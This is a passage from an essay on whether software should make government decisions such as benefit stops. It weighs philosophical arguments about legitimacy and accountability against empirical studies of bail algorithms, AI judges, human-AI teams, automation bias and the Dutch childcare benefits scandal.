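Estlund argues that a right to rule needs a justification that every qualified point of view could accept. Crazy or vicious views don't qualify, but many mistaken ones do. Suppose a country gave extra votes to graduates. Even if graduates were wiser on average, they would also tend to be richer and to come from particular groups, and they might share undetected biases. A citizen who rejected the scheme for this reason could be wrong about the graduates without being unreasonable, and Estlund thinks her objection is enough to defeat the scheme.

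A similar citizen might distrust the benefits program. She could suspect that officers had wrongly treated seasonal workers as cheats for years, that the program had learned to do the same from their files, and that auditors who checked it against those files would find nothing wrong. Her objection would be reasonable until somebody thoroughly compared the program's results with independent evidence, such as employers' pay records. After that, it would be harder to call her doubts qualified, at least about questions as narrow as whether a family's income exceeded the limit.

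Estlund does not think that people can escape authority simply by refusing it. In one example, a flight attendant takes charge after a plane crash and tells a passenger to help the injured. The passenger refuses to accept her authority, but Estlund concludes that he is under it anyway because his refusal is wrong. This view is close to Arneson's view of the lifeguards. Estlund can accept the flight attendant's authority and still reject rule by experts because, at a crash, no sensible person doubts who knows what to do.

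Estlund requires that a government's authority be justifiable to all qualified points of view, but it is hard to say who counts as qualified. If only people with correct views do, the requirement adds nothing beyond the justification being correct. If nearly everyone does, no government could meet it. An instrumentalist will suspect that Estlund chose the boundary so that democracy would meet the requirement.

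### Elections bind the losers too

Suppose a woman who believes the wisest should govern is on the losing side of an election. The new government's laws bind her, although she accepts neither them nor the procedure that produced them. She can ask the majority Estlund's question, "what makes you boss?", because having more votes does not obviously give anyone a right to rule either.

Estlund answers that majority rule does not place anyone formally above anyone else, because each person has one vote. Rule by experts requires people to accept that others are their superiors, which someone could reasonably dispute, so it needs more justification.

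This difference is real, but it can matter very little to people who are always outvoted. Arneson asks readers to suppose that in mid-twentieth-century Northern Ireland, a stable Protestant majority passed laws that subordinated Catholics in many ways, while every Catholic kept the vote and the freedom to campaign. The laws would have created a rigid hierarchy even though the procedure ranked nobody. Arneson concludes that someone who cares about people living as equals might, in some circumstances, do better to support an undemocratic government that protected them from one another.

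The instrumentalist can therefore argue that both sides impose a procedure on people who reject it. If Estlund may discount the objections of a citizen who wants the wise to rule, he has to explain why he may not also discount those of a citizen who distrusts a well-tested program. His best answer is that people disagree much more about what makes a government wise than about what makes a sum correct. This is a better argument for electing a parliament than for having human officers check incomes.

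### Where the two sides meet

Instrumentalists have strong reasons of their own to want accountable rulers. Appeals and elections discourage abuse and reveal mistakes that rulers would otherwise miss. An instrumentalist will want to know whether each safeguard works and what its drawbacks are, but can ask this while supporting accountability in general.

Most proceduralists do not think that a fair procedure is enough. A coin toss treats both sides equally, but almost nobody would use one to decide whether a family should lose its benefits. Estlund requires democracy to do better than a random choice among policies. He first excludes any arrangement that some qualified people could not accept, and holds that, of those left, the one that tends to decide best has authority.

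The political theorist Laura Valentini suggests that the choice between them depends on how deeply people reasonably disagree about justice. When the disagreement is thin, she thinks we should value democracy only for its results, if at all. When it is deep, we should also value democracy for itself, as something that justice demands. She believes deep disagreement is widespread in real politics. Her distinction could apply within a single agency. Hardly anyone disputes how to add up a family's wages, so it makes sense to choose whoever or whatever does it best. But people disagree deeply about how poor a family must be before the public should help it, and more accurate arithmetic will not resolve that disagreement.

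### A better ruler who answers to nobody

Some disagreement remains after all these concessions. Suppose a program sets the income limit, decides every case and reviews every objection, and does all this better than any parliament or agency ever has, even by the standards of people who opposed it. Suppose also that nobody can overrule it, change it or switch it off.

People would need a way to know that the program was still better. Sætra's society learned to trust it through testing. If the tests continue and somebody can act on the results, the testers still oversee the program. If the tests stop, the evidence goes out of date as jobs, prices and families change. If they continue but nobody can act on the results, people might discover that the program has begun to fail and be unable to correct it. An instrumentalist has good reason to refuse either risk, however well the program has done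 so far.

Philosophers can stipulate that a ruler will never fail, and then ask whether its harmless power is still objectionable when nobody can check it. Philip Pettit, who defines freedom as not being under anyone's domination, thinks it is. Arneson discusses a troll that lives under a bridge and could stop people crossing, although everyone knows it is firmly disposed never to do so. On Pettit's account, the troll still dominates the travellers. Arneson finds this hard to reconcile with another of Pettit's tests, by which people are free if they can look one another in the eye without reason for fear or deference, since the travellers can do that with the troll. He adds that mere domination is a less urgent problem than actual bullying, which a powerful but well-behaved ruler might prevent.

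The troll is an easier case than the program because it leaves people alone. Every night the program takes money from some families and gives it to others, and it determines what counts as need. Someone who thought the limit should be higher could never change it, even if she persuaded the whole country. If no person controls the program, her social standing is no lower than her neighbours', and Kolodny's objection to social inferiority may not apply. Her complaint is that the community can no longer act on a change of mind.

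An instrumentalist can reply that the program already takes account of what people want, and will raise the limit if that would be best. She thinks being able to change one's mind is valuable mainly because one might be wrong. The proceduralist thinks that when people can revisit a decision, it is theirs in a way that a good decision made for them by a wise ruler is not. Neither can prove the other wrong by citing a track record, because they already agree on what the record is.

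A country could usually keep most of the benefit by using the program and retaining the power to overrule it. This power does little harm to the results if people rarely use it, or use it well. The choice between good results and human control is hard only when the power to intervene spoils the results, for instance because ministers would raise the limit before each election and lower it afterwards. Legislatures that face this problem with interest rates make central banks independent, but they can still amend the law that grants this independence. A proceduralist who insists on keeping at least that much control over the benefits program has to say how many wrongly stopped payments they would accept in exchange.

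## How much accuracy is accountability worth?

How many wrongly stopped payments are acceptable depends partly on facts. An instrumentalist who wants software to make the decisions because it makes better ones needs evidence that officials get many cases wrong, that the software gets fewer of the same cases wrong, and that people catch its mistakes about as often as they catch an official's. Researchers can check all three claims, but they have studied initial decisions much more than corrections.

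### Like cases, different officials

The best-known evidence of inconsistency comes from American asylum cases. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, compared judges who sat in the same immigration courts. In Miami, one judge granted asylum to 5 percent of Colombian applicants and another granted it to 88 percent.

We can use these figures to estimate error even though nobody knows which applicants deserved asylum. If the two judges had decided the same 100 cases, they would have disagreed about at least 83 of them. If every case has a right answer, one judge would have been wrong each time, making at least 83 mistakes in 200 decisions, or more than 40 percent. In practice judges hear different cases, and some may see more applicants with good lawyers, so the true figure could be lower. But differences between cases are unlikely to explain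 such a wide gap.

Sean Rehaag has studied the same problem in Canada's Federal Court, in articles with "luck of the draw" in their titles. Language models now make this research easier because they can read thousands of decisions and record the results. *Gender, Sexual Orientation, and the One-Year Refugee Bar* (2026), a study of Canadian refugee cases, used two models to record the outcomes of 555 decisions. The models disagreed about only one, but recording an outcome is much easier than deciding a case.

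Unwanted variation of this kind is called noise, as distinct from bias, which pushes decisions in a consistent direction. In *Governing by Algorithm?* (2022), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that algorithms remove noise, and that they can also reduce bias because they use statistical predictors instead of mental shortcuts. His examples in *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (2023) come from bail hearings, where judges, compared with an algorithm, give too much weight to the current charge and are swayed by the defendant's mugshot. Sunstein accepts that an algorithm can perpetuate discrimination reflected in its data, but he thinks a well-built one could do much to reduce discrimination.

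Mills (2023), in *The Misuse of Algorithms in Society*, largely accepts Sunstein's theory but argues that governments will misuse algorithms if they neglect the empirical and technical difficulties. One difficulty is that consistent decisions can still be wrong. A program that rejected every asylum claim would have no noise, but it would reject all the valid claims too.

Language models may not even be consistent. *Street-Level AI* (2025) used real records to test how models rank homeless households for help, and found that the rankings changed between models and between runs of the same model. An agency could fix the settings so that identical files always get identical answers, but a family's ranking would still depend on luck if describing the family in slightly different words changed the result.

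### The New York bail study

Bail is the area where researchers have most thoroughly tested the claim that software makes fewer mistakes than people. American judges must decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and the decision depends heavily on what they predict he will do if released. That prediction can turn out to be false, unlike a judgement about who deserves asylum.

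In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used records of several hundred thousand defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a program on some of the records to predict who would miss a court date, and tested it on the rest. In a simulation, following the program's ranking cut missed court dates, which the study's headline figures count as crime, by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people. Alternatively, it cut the number of people in jail by up to 41.9 percent without increasing missed court dates.

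Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. If judges release some men with bad records because their families have come to court to support them, those men may be safer than their records suggest. A program trained on their outcomes would then underestimate the risk from jailed men with the same records.

Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by comparing lenient and strict judges, who saw similar defendants because courts assigned cases more or less by chance. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The researchers know how the lenient judge's 90 behaved, so they can count the 10 that the program ranks as riskiest as jailed and compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80. If fewer of the program's 80 missed court, the program chose better than the strict judge did.

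This method can test a program that jails more people than a lenient judge, but not one that releases people whom the judges jailed. The possible fall in jail numbers therefore depends on assuming that the jailed people, if released, would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. The results also come from a simulation, in which no judge had to use the program and no defendant had a chance to respond to it.

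### Later bail research

Many American judges now see a risk score but are free to override it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent beat the algorithm. This supports letting some people overrule software, provided that somebody has checked their record of doing so.

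A randomised trial in Wisconsin, reported in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), was less favourable to the software. It compared a judge's decisions about cash bail with and without recommendations from the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used scoring system. The recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and relying on the score alone would have made them less accurate. An earlier paper based on the trial's preliminary data, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found that the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions, though it may have made them more lenient for women and stricter for men whom it rated as risky.

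These results don't necessarily contradict the New York study. The Public Safety Assessment adds up points for a few facts about a defendant's age and record, whereas the New York program learned complicated patterns from a lot of data. The courts and the measures of success also differed. The claim that software predicts better than judges is too general to be true or false, so an agency would have to test its own program on its own cases. In *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, Coglianese and Lai (2022) favour comparing digital systems with existing human ones instead of with perfection, and they also recommend deciding case by case.

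A newer trial in Utah may help with the problem of unseen outcomes. *Triage Score* (2026) includes everything the judges could see when they decided, including the written statements that police use to justify an arrest. This makes it easier to tell whether a judge who ignored the score had a reason that was missing from the usual data. But someone a judge orders released may stay in custody because of another charge or an immigration case.

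### Language models as judges

Officials who decide benefits and asylum cases must read and interpret documents as well as make predictions. Language models can do some of this, but evidence of how well they do it quickly goes out of date.

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested several models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. GPT-4.1 correctly extracted more than 97 percent of formal details such as dates and parties. Across all the models, however, legal reasoning was less than 40 percent accurate, and their written decisions cited provisions that were irrelevant or did not exist. Newer models may well do better, but the result is a warning against trusting a program with legal decisions because it extracts formal details accurately.

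In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated on GPT-4o an experiment previously run on 31 American federal judges. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed in an imaginary war crimes appeal and whether the lower court had followed precedent. GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent and ignored sympathy, as law students had done, while the federal judges had done the opposite. In a 2026 lecture, summarised in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner described a further experiment about which jurisdiction's law applied. Human judges answered inconsistently and sometimes made mistakes, while the models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes.

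Someone who thinks judges should only apply the rules would say the models did better in both experiments. Kieffaber (2026), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, argues that textualists, who think judges should follow the words of a statute, ought to welcome machine judges. Posner is less enthusiastic and asks whether anyone would want law students as judges. Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, argue that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers, even to work out what a word in a contract or statute means.

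In the largest field experiment so far, reported in *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to groups with and without access to JudgeGPT, a language model built to assist judges in their courts. In a district where a typical share of judges had the assistant and training in how to use it, courts resolved about 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3 percent. Appeals fell slightly, which is mildly reassuring about quality, though people also give up on appeals because they lack money or hope. The judges still made the decisions, so the experiment does not show that the model could have made them. It does suggest that software can free up time, which an agency could spend hearing objections.

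### Huq's right to a well-calibrated machine

Huq concluded before most of these studies appeared that a right to a human decision would often give people a worse one. He points out that American courts ask whether a procedure keeps the risk of error acceptably low across all the cases it handles, and do not promise everyone a correct decision. If people are entitled to that low risk of error, and a machine makes fewer errors than officials, then requiring officials to decide works against what people are entitled to. He cites Flint, Michigan, which stopped using an effective program for locating dangerous water pipes in 2018 under pressure from residents. The city went back to having people decide where to look, and they found defective pipes much less often.

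He tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court. A well-calibrated program in his sense does not rely on flawed training data and meets common industry standards, though lawyers would still have to work out what due process, privacy and equality require of it. He limits the argument to decisions that governments make in large numbers and have plenty of past data on, and he excludes decisions with an ethical component. Checking a family's income falls well within these limits, but deciding whether the brother's pension ought to count probably doesn't.

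Huq also doubts that individual appeals always help. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?*, he imagines wealthy parents successfully challenging low grades their children deserved, which would increase the number of wrong grades. He wants reviews to focus on how the program performs overall and how to improve it.

Solove and Matsumi (2024) object that using a machine to make a decision can change what the decision is about. They argue that software relies too much on facts that are easy to count, so it leaves out much that matters in a human life. Huq's exclusion of ethical decisions answers this objection only if an agency can identify those decisions beforehand, and the brother's pension looked like routine arithmetic until the mother explained it.

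A more basic objection is that a wronged family needs more than a good system. Huq himself recounts a case first described by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was refused housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the mistake came to light only when a conscientious official looked into the result. Even an excellent program will sometimes make such a mistake, and knowing that the program met industry standards would be little comfort to Taylor.

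Huq could accept this, since a right to a good machine does not rule out having someone available to correct it. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes him as wanting better decisions, whether people or machines make them. His proposal also needs someone to be accountable for the program, because a court that finds the program badly calibrated has to order someone to fix it. So Huq rejects the requirement that a person be accountable for each decision, but he relies on something close to a requirement that a person be accountable for the system.

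### Volokh's test for an AI judge

Eugene Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, would let a machine decide some of the cases that Huq excludes. (He is not the Volokh who reviewed the privatisation debate.) He proposes to evaluate an AI judge by its opinions, not by how it produced them.

In Volokh's test, the program and perhaps ten average judges each write opinions in the same cases, and a panel of experts, such as retired judges, evaluates the opinions without knowing who wrote them. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average competitor. It does not have to match the best judge in the country, because that judge would not otherwise hear most cases.

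Volokh asks the panel which opinions persuade it, rather than which are correct, because experts often disagree about the correct answer to a legal question and sometimes think several are defensible. He tests fact-finding separately, using recorded testimony in cases where the organisers know what happened.

A program that passed could start by drafting opinions for a judge. If judges almost never needed to change its drafts, Volokh would promote it to making the decisions, as law firms promote junior lawyers whose work has proved reliable. He thinks using the program could also remove the effects of judges' prejudices, such as favoring charismatic people or lawyers who contributed to an election campaign.

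It is unclear how well the test would detect prejudice, because the program passes by persuading people who may share the prejudice. Volokh relies on retired judges' long experience of resisting manipulation. That experience should protect them against bad arguments, but it is less likely to do so when the arguments appeal to assumptions they have never questioned.

Posner raises a different problem, that a model's stated reasons may not be what led to its decision. Volokh can reply that this is often true of judges too. But if the written reasons had no influence on the result, a panel that admires them has learned little about how the program will decide the next case. A small competition is also unlikely to reveal the rare, bizarre mistakes that matter most when a program decides thousands of cases.

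*John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* rejects the test in principle. It holds that an AI judge would be undesirable even if it accurately predicted what a good judge would decide, because the prediction would come from patterns in legal texts. This argument is persuasive if a legal decision has to be made for legal reasons, but it will not convince Volokh, who thinks a sound opinion is all we need from a judge.

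His comparison with promotion has the same problem as appointing a program to public office, since the program would gain the power without the duties. The test could show that the program deserves to be trusted with decisions, but somebody else would still have to answer for them.

### A worked example

The following figures are invented. Suppose the benefits agency decides 100,000 cases a year, and every mistake is a payment wrongly stopped. The number of mistakes that remain after corrections is:

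errors left = cases × error rate × (1 − share corrected)

| Arrangement | Error rate | Share corrected | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers decide | 6% | 50% | 3,000 |
| Software decides, with few corrections | 4% | 10% | 3,600 |
| Software decides, and an officer can reverse it | 4% | 50% | 2,000 |
| Better software decides, with no corrections | 1% | 0% | 1,000 |

The software with the 4 percent error rate makes 2,000 fewer mistakes than the officers, but it leaves 600 more families without their money if people struggle to get its mistakes corrected. To do as well as the officers, the agency must correct at least 25 percent of the software's 4,000 mistakes, leaving no more than 3,000 uncorrected. An agency that compares only error rates could easily choose the worse system.

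With the first three arrangements, nobody has to choose between accuracy and accountability. In the best one, software decides and an officer can reverse its decisions. Instrumentalists will choose this arrangement because it leaves the fewest errors, and anyone who accepts the review version can choose this arrangement too.

The better software is a harder case because it leaves 1,000 fewer errors than the reviewed software, but nobody can correct or answer for the errors that remain. An instrumentalist has a strong reason to prefer it, as long as it can be trusted to stay that accurate. Lazar would call this use of power illegitimate, even if he thought the end good enough to justify it. Someone with a mixed view such as Danaher's has to weigh the loss of understanding and participation against 1,000 families' payments. Anyone who holds the strict form of the condition must keep the reviewed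 software and accept that 1,000 more families will lose money each year.

The agency could try to avoid the choice by adding reviewers to the better software. If they corrected half its errors and made none of their own, only 500 would remain, but reviewers do make errors. Suppose 10,000 families appeal, including all 1,000 whose payments the software wrongly stopped, and the reviewers get one appeal in ten wrong. They correct 900 of the software's errors but also restore payments to 900 families who should not have them. With the 100 errors they miss, the total is still 1,000, and it would rise with more unfounded appeals. Huq's worry about appeals therefore becomes more serious as software improves, because more of the decisions that people challenge will be correct.

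However, the two kinds of error do different harm. The reviewers have kept 900 families from missing their rent but overpaid 900 others. An instrumentalist who thinks hardship is worse than overpayment should still want the reviewers. She would close the appeals office only if review did more harm than good even after she gave hardship its proper weight. The proceduralist would keep it open even then, believing that power should be open to challenge.

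### What the calculation leaves out

The formula counts errors as if they were independent. Officers' mistakes are scattered, so a family that meets a careless officer this year may meet a careful one next year. But a flaw in a program affects every family in the same position, every month. Such errors are harder to escape but easier to fix, because one correction to the program can help everyone affected. The formula's "share corrected" should distinguish repaying one family from changing the rule, a difference that mattered a great deal under Robodebt.

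The total also does not show who bears the errors. Using bail records from New York City, *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) found that a machine-learning program with no data on race recommended release 8 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants who posed the same risk. Huq notes that it is generally impossible to equalise every measure of wrongful suspicion between groups, so someone has to choose which measure matters. He argues that returning the decisions to people would not remove this choice and might add errors. That is a good reason to keep the more accurate program, but the people who bear most of its errors are entitled to ask who made the choice and why.

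People may also disagree about what counts as an error. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* suggests that the Public Safety Assessment's recommendations may be too severe unless a community puts great weight on preventing missed court dates and new crimes. Jailing the same person could then be correct in one county and a mistake in another. In Posner and Saran's experiment, the judges who responded to a sympathetic defendant either broke the rules or understood something about justice that the model's decisions didn't reflect. Posner thinks some cases are close enough to go either way, and in those cases, he says, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

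The benefits agency would face this problem as soon as it tried to measure its error rates. If auditors follow the form, they will mark the software right for counting the brother's pension and an officer wrong for leaving it out. If they ask what the legislature was trying to achieve, they will do the reverse. By that second standard, some of the errors in the officers' 6 percent might be good decisions, and the software's 4 percent error rate might be too low.

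## Do human overseers deliberate and keep control in practice?

The worked example assumed that officers who could reverse the software's decisions would correct half of its mistakes. There is reason to doubt that real officers would manage this. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that engineers automate a job because a machine does it better than people, and then ask people to notice when the machine goes wrong. She called this one of the "ironies of automation".

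The accountable-person condition also requires someone to deliberate about the decision and answer for it, not only to catch mistakes. An officer might miss many of the program's errors but have honest reasons for every stop she approved, while another might catch more errors by following a checklist she doesn't understand.

### What an overseer needs

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, call human oversight effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. By this definition, an agency cannot claim to have effective oversight merely because it has appointed an overseer.

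They divide oversight into monitoring and intervening. To monitor the benefits program, an officer must have the right information, notice the part that matters and interpret it correctly. If her screen shows only a name and a risk score, she lacks the information. If the brother's pension is one line among 200 bank entries, she may overlook it or mistake it for hidden earnings. To intervene, she needs the authority, skill and willingness to stop the decision, and a practical way to do so in time.

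Overseers are likely to have little time for each decision. An officer who works 150 hours a month and signs all 3,000 stops has three minutes for each, but a careful review takes half an hour. If 60 of the stops are wrong, she will see 49 correct ones for every mistake. Gaube and colleagues note that people are bad at watching passively for long periods, and that productivity targets can make this worse by rewarding staff who accept the software's output quickly.

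Her motives matter too. If she can approve a stop with one click but needs a written justification and a supervisor's signature to overrule it, she has an incentive to approve. And an officer who thinks most claimants are cheats could fail to protect them even with all the time and authority she needs. For this reason, Sarah Sterz and colleagues list self-control and fitting intentions alongside knowledge and causal power in their 2024 account of effective oversight, which influenced the new framework.

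Overseers can also lose the skill that qualified them for the job. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. Before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28 percent of examinations. Afterwards, they did so in about 22 percent of the examinations they performed without it. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop. But a benefits officer who has not assessed a family's income for five years may similarly struggle to spot a bad assessment.

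Since one person is unlikely to meet all these conditions, Gaube and colleagues recommend dividing oversight among several roles. An officer could check individual stops while engineers look for patterns over several weeks and a compliance officer enforces legal duties. The engineers' work resembles inspecting an agent's records against rules set in advance. But when Gaube and colleagues tried their framework on a hiring system, they found a risk that two people formally responsible for oversight would each leave it to the other.

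### Officials who did not know why a family was on the list

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a program that scored applications for childcare benefit by how likely they were to be wrong or fraudulent. An official had to review high-scoring applications by hand. In 2021 Amnesty International reported that the official got no information about why an application had scored high. One of the program's risk factors was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

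An official who does not know that nationality raised a family's score cannot discount it. She may also search the file harder because she assumes the score reflects a real problem. In childcare paperwork she would often find a fault, such as a missing signature or a small unpaid fee. The authority read the law so strictly that one such fault could cost a family its whole benefit for the year, and many parents had to repay tens of thousands of euros.

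The program was only one cause of the affair. Investigators also pursued families because they suspected the childcare agencies those families used, and the highest administrative court upheld the strict reading of the law until 2019. So people did much of the harm without being misled by a program. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the result an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the following month.

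Sandra Palmen, a senior lawyer at the authority, understood what had gone wrong in one group of cases. In 2017 she advised in a memo that the authority had treated these parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and she could not reverse any of the cases herself. The reviewing officials, who did have some power over individual files, did not know why they were looking at them.

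### Which advice do officials follow?

Automation bias is people's tendency to follow a machine even when other evidence contradicts it. Psychologists documented it decades ago among pilots and other operators. Experiments on government work suggest that prejudice and prior opinion may matter at least as much in how officials respond to a program.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three such experiments from the Netherlands in 2023. Participants received a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with evidence that contradicted it. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, the 605 participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert.

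The second experiment had 904 participants and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more willing to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. An officer who behaved this way would mostly correct the program's mistakes about families she already thought well of.

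They then repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence. But they ran it shortly after the childcare benefits affair, which they suggest had made officials more alert to discrimination. If they are right, selective adherence may return as memory of the affair fades. Civil servants may also be less prone to it than other people, and the experiment cannot distinguish these explanations.

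Police officers seem to be selective in a different way. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave Dutch officers a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional judgement, and explaining the recommendations did not increase their trust. Officers may therefore resist bad recommendations if their own judgement is good, but they are unlikely to let the system correct them when they are wrong.

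### When adding a person makes decisions worse

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that each compared the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two combined. In over 95 percent of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as an officer would under the case-by-case version of the accountable-person condition.

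On average, the human-AI combinations scored 0.64 above people alone (a medium to large gain) but 0.23 below whichever of the two, human or AI, did better alone (a small loss). Vaccaro and colleagues measure these differences with Hedges' g, which is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread in the results.

The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 over the people alone. When the AI was better, adding people cost 0.54 compared with leaving the AI to work alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with research that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

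| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% correct | 69% correct |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% correct | 73% correct | 90% correct |

Some researchers suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. The American bail judges fit this pattern, since only a few of them overrode a risk score successfully.

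Combining people with AI worked better when they had to create something, such as a text or an image, than when they had to choose among fixed options, though the average gain on creative tasks was too uncertain to rule out no gain. Stopping a payment is a choice among fixed options, and tasks of that kind showed a loss on average. Showing people explanations or the AI's level of confidence made no significant difference.

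An agency could describe the hotel-review result as either a success or a failure. People working with the AI made 14 fewer mistakes in every 100 decisions than people alone, but four more than the AI would have made alone. Someone who thinks the AI has no right to decide alone will consider the first comparison the relevant one. An instrumentalist will ask what benefit justifies the four extra mistakes.

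These experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023 and tested older systems, mostly outside real workplaces. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, infer from them that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. This goes a little too far, because the loss is measured against the AI working alone, and a human working with a better model could still make fewer mistakes than before. But as models improve, the AI will outperform the human on more tasks, and on those tasks it will be harder to defend human approval as a way of improving accuracy.

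The benefits agency could try dividing the decision so that the program adds up the payments and an officer considers only whether the money really belongs to the family. Researchers have barely tested this arrangement. Vaccaro and colleagues found just three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. The average gain across the three was 0.22 and was not statistically significant.

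### Green's case against oversight policies

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise officials' discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green concludes that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies expect of them.

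An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone sign them. Giving that person real discretion may not help, because people often overrule a program's correct recommendations and follow its wrong ones. Policies that ask for meaningful oversight typically expect the overseer to understand the program and weigh all the evidence independently. But Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and others in which automation bias persisted after training. In London, police officers judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were.

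Green's larger complaint is that oversight policies "legitimize" flawed algorithms by making them seem safe. The policies win acceptance for systems that may not be legitimate. The Austrian employment service, for example, praised the objectivity and precision of a program that sorts jobseekers, but when critics pointed out the program's limitations, the service called it a mere "second opinion" that staff would review. An agency that argues this way can take credit for the program's successes and blame staff for its failures.

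Green is also sceptical of human review on request. It puts the burden on people whom a decision has already harmed, many of whom do not know they can ask for a review, and he expects reviewers to overrule programs badly. The first objection is strong and fits the experience of the Dutch families. The second is less convincing for appeals, because much of Green's evidence comes from people who saw a prediction and had to decide whether to trust it, whereas a reviewer who hears from the mother gets information that was not available to the program.

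Green would let governments use programs under supervision, but he would shift the burden of proof to the agency. Before using a program for high-stakes decisions, the agency would have to show in writing that the program is reliable and suits the kind of decision, and that staff can oversee it as proposed. The agency would test the arrangement first with ordinary volunteers and then with its own officials, and the public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. The agency would then monitor how staff used the program, for instance by checking whether they overruled it more often for one racial group than another.

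Without evidence that oversight works, Green would assume that it does not. This seems right for an agency that uses oversight to justify an otherwise unacceptable program. But when a program's reliability and the need for discretion favor different choices, he leaves the decision to people by default, without requiring similar proof that they decide well. The asylum judges in Miami, whose decisions differed so widely, would be unlikely to pass such a test. An instrumentalist would require the same proof for every arrangement, including the existing one.

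### Operators who take the blame

In 2020 police in Detroit arrested a man because of a plainly wrong facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed how the police had used it, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work. Green points out that the chief had said the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The detectives should have been more careful, but their superiors had chosen to give them a tool that was nearly always wrong.

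The case fits the idea of a moral crumple zone, which *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) develops through a series of accidents. The first is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct reading of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from a tank that stayed full. They thought there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted.

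Within two weeks of the accident, a newspaper blamed human error in a front-page headline. The operators had made mistakes, but other people had designed the misleading control room, and managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that set off the accident. Even the presidential commission, which found problems throughout the plant's organisation, wrote that the accident would have been minor except for human failures.

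Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. When she wrote, it was uncertain whether the safety driver would face charges. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for charging the company, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber for doing too little about people's well-known tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works.

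Elish's evidence consists of a few prominent accidents and the reporting on them, so it cannot establish how often operators are blamed for what they could not control. It also does not show that operators should never be blamed. It is unfair to treat the nearest person as the whole explanation for an accident, and doing so leaves the people who designed that person's job free to design the next one the same way.

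### Feeling responsible for a crash

Overseers may also blame themselves. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to watch videos from a delivery drone that got into trouble ten times, for instance because of bad weather. Each time, the screen displayed six possible actions, and the participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Some participants could choose any of the six, while for others an AI system had blocked the unsafe ones, leaving four, two or one.

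During the first nine flights, the right action was always available. The researchers set up the tenth so that the drone would crash no matter what the participant chose. Afterwards, they asked all the participants how responsible they felt.

People with only one available action felt less responsible than the others, and felt they had contributed less to the crash and known less about the situation. There was no significant difference between people with two, four and six options. Faas and colleagues find this encouraging because it suggests designers can remove dangerous options without making overseers feel detached from the outcome.

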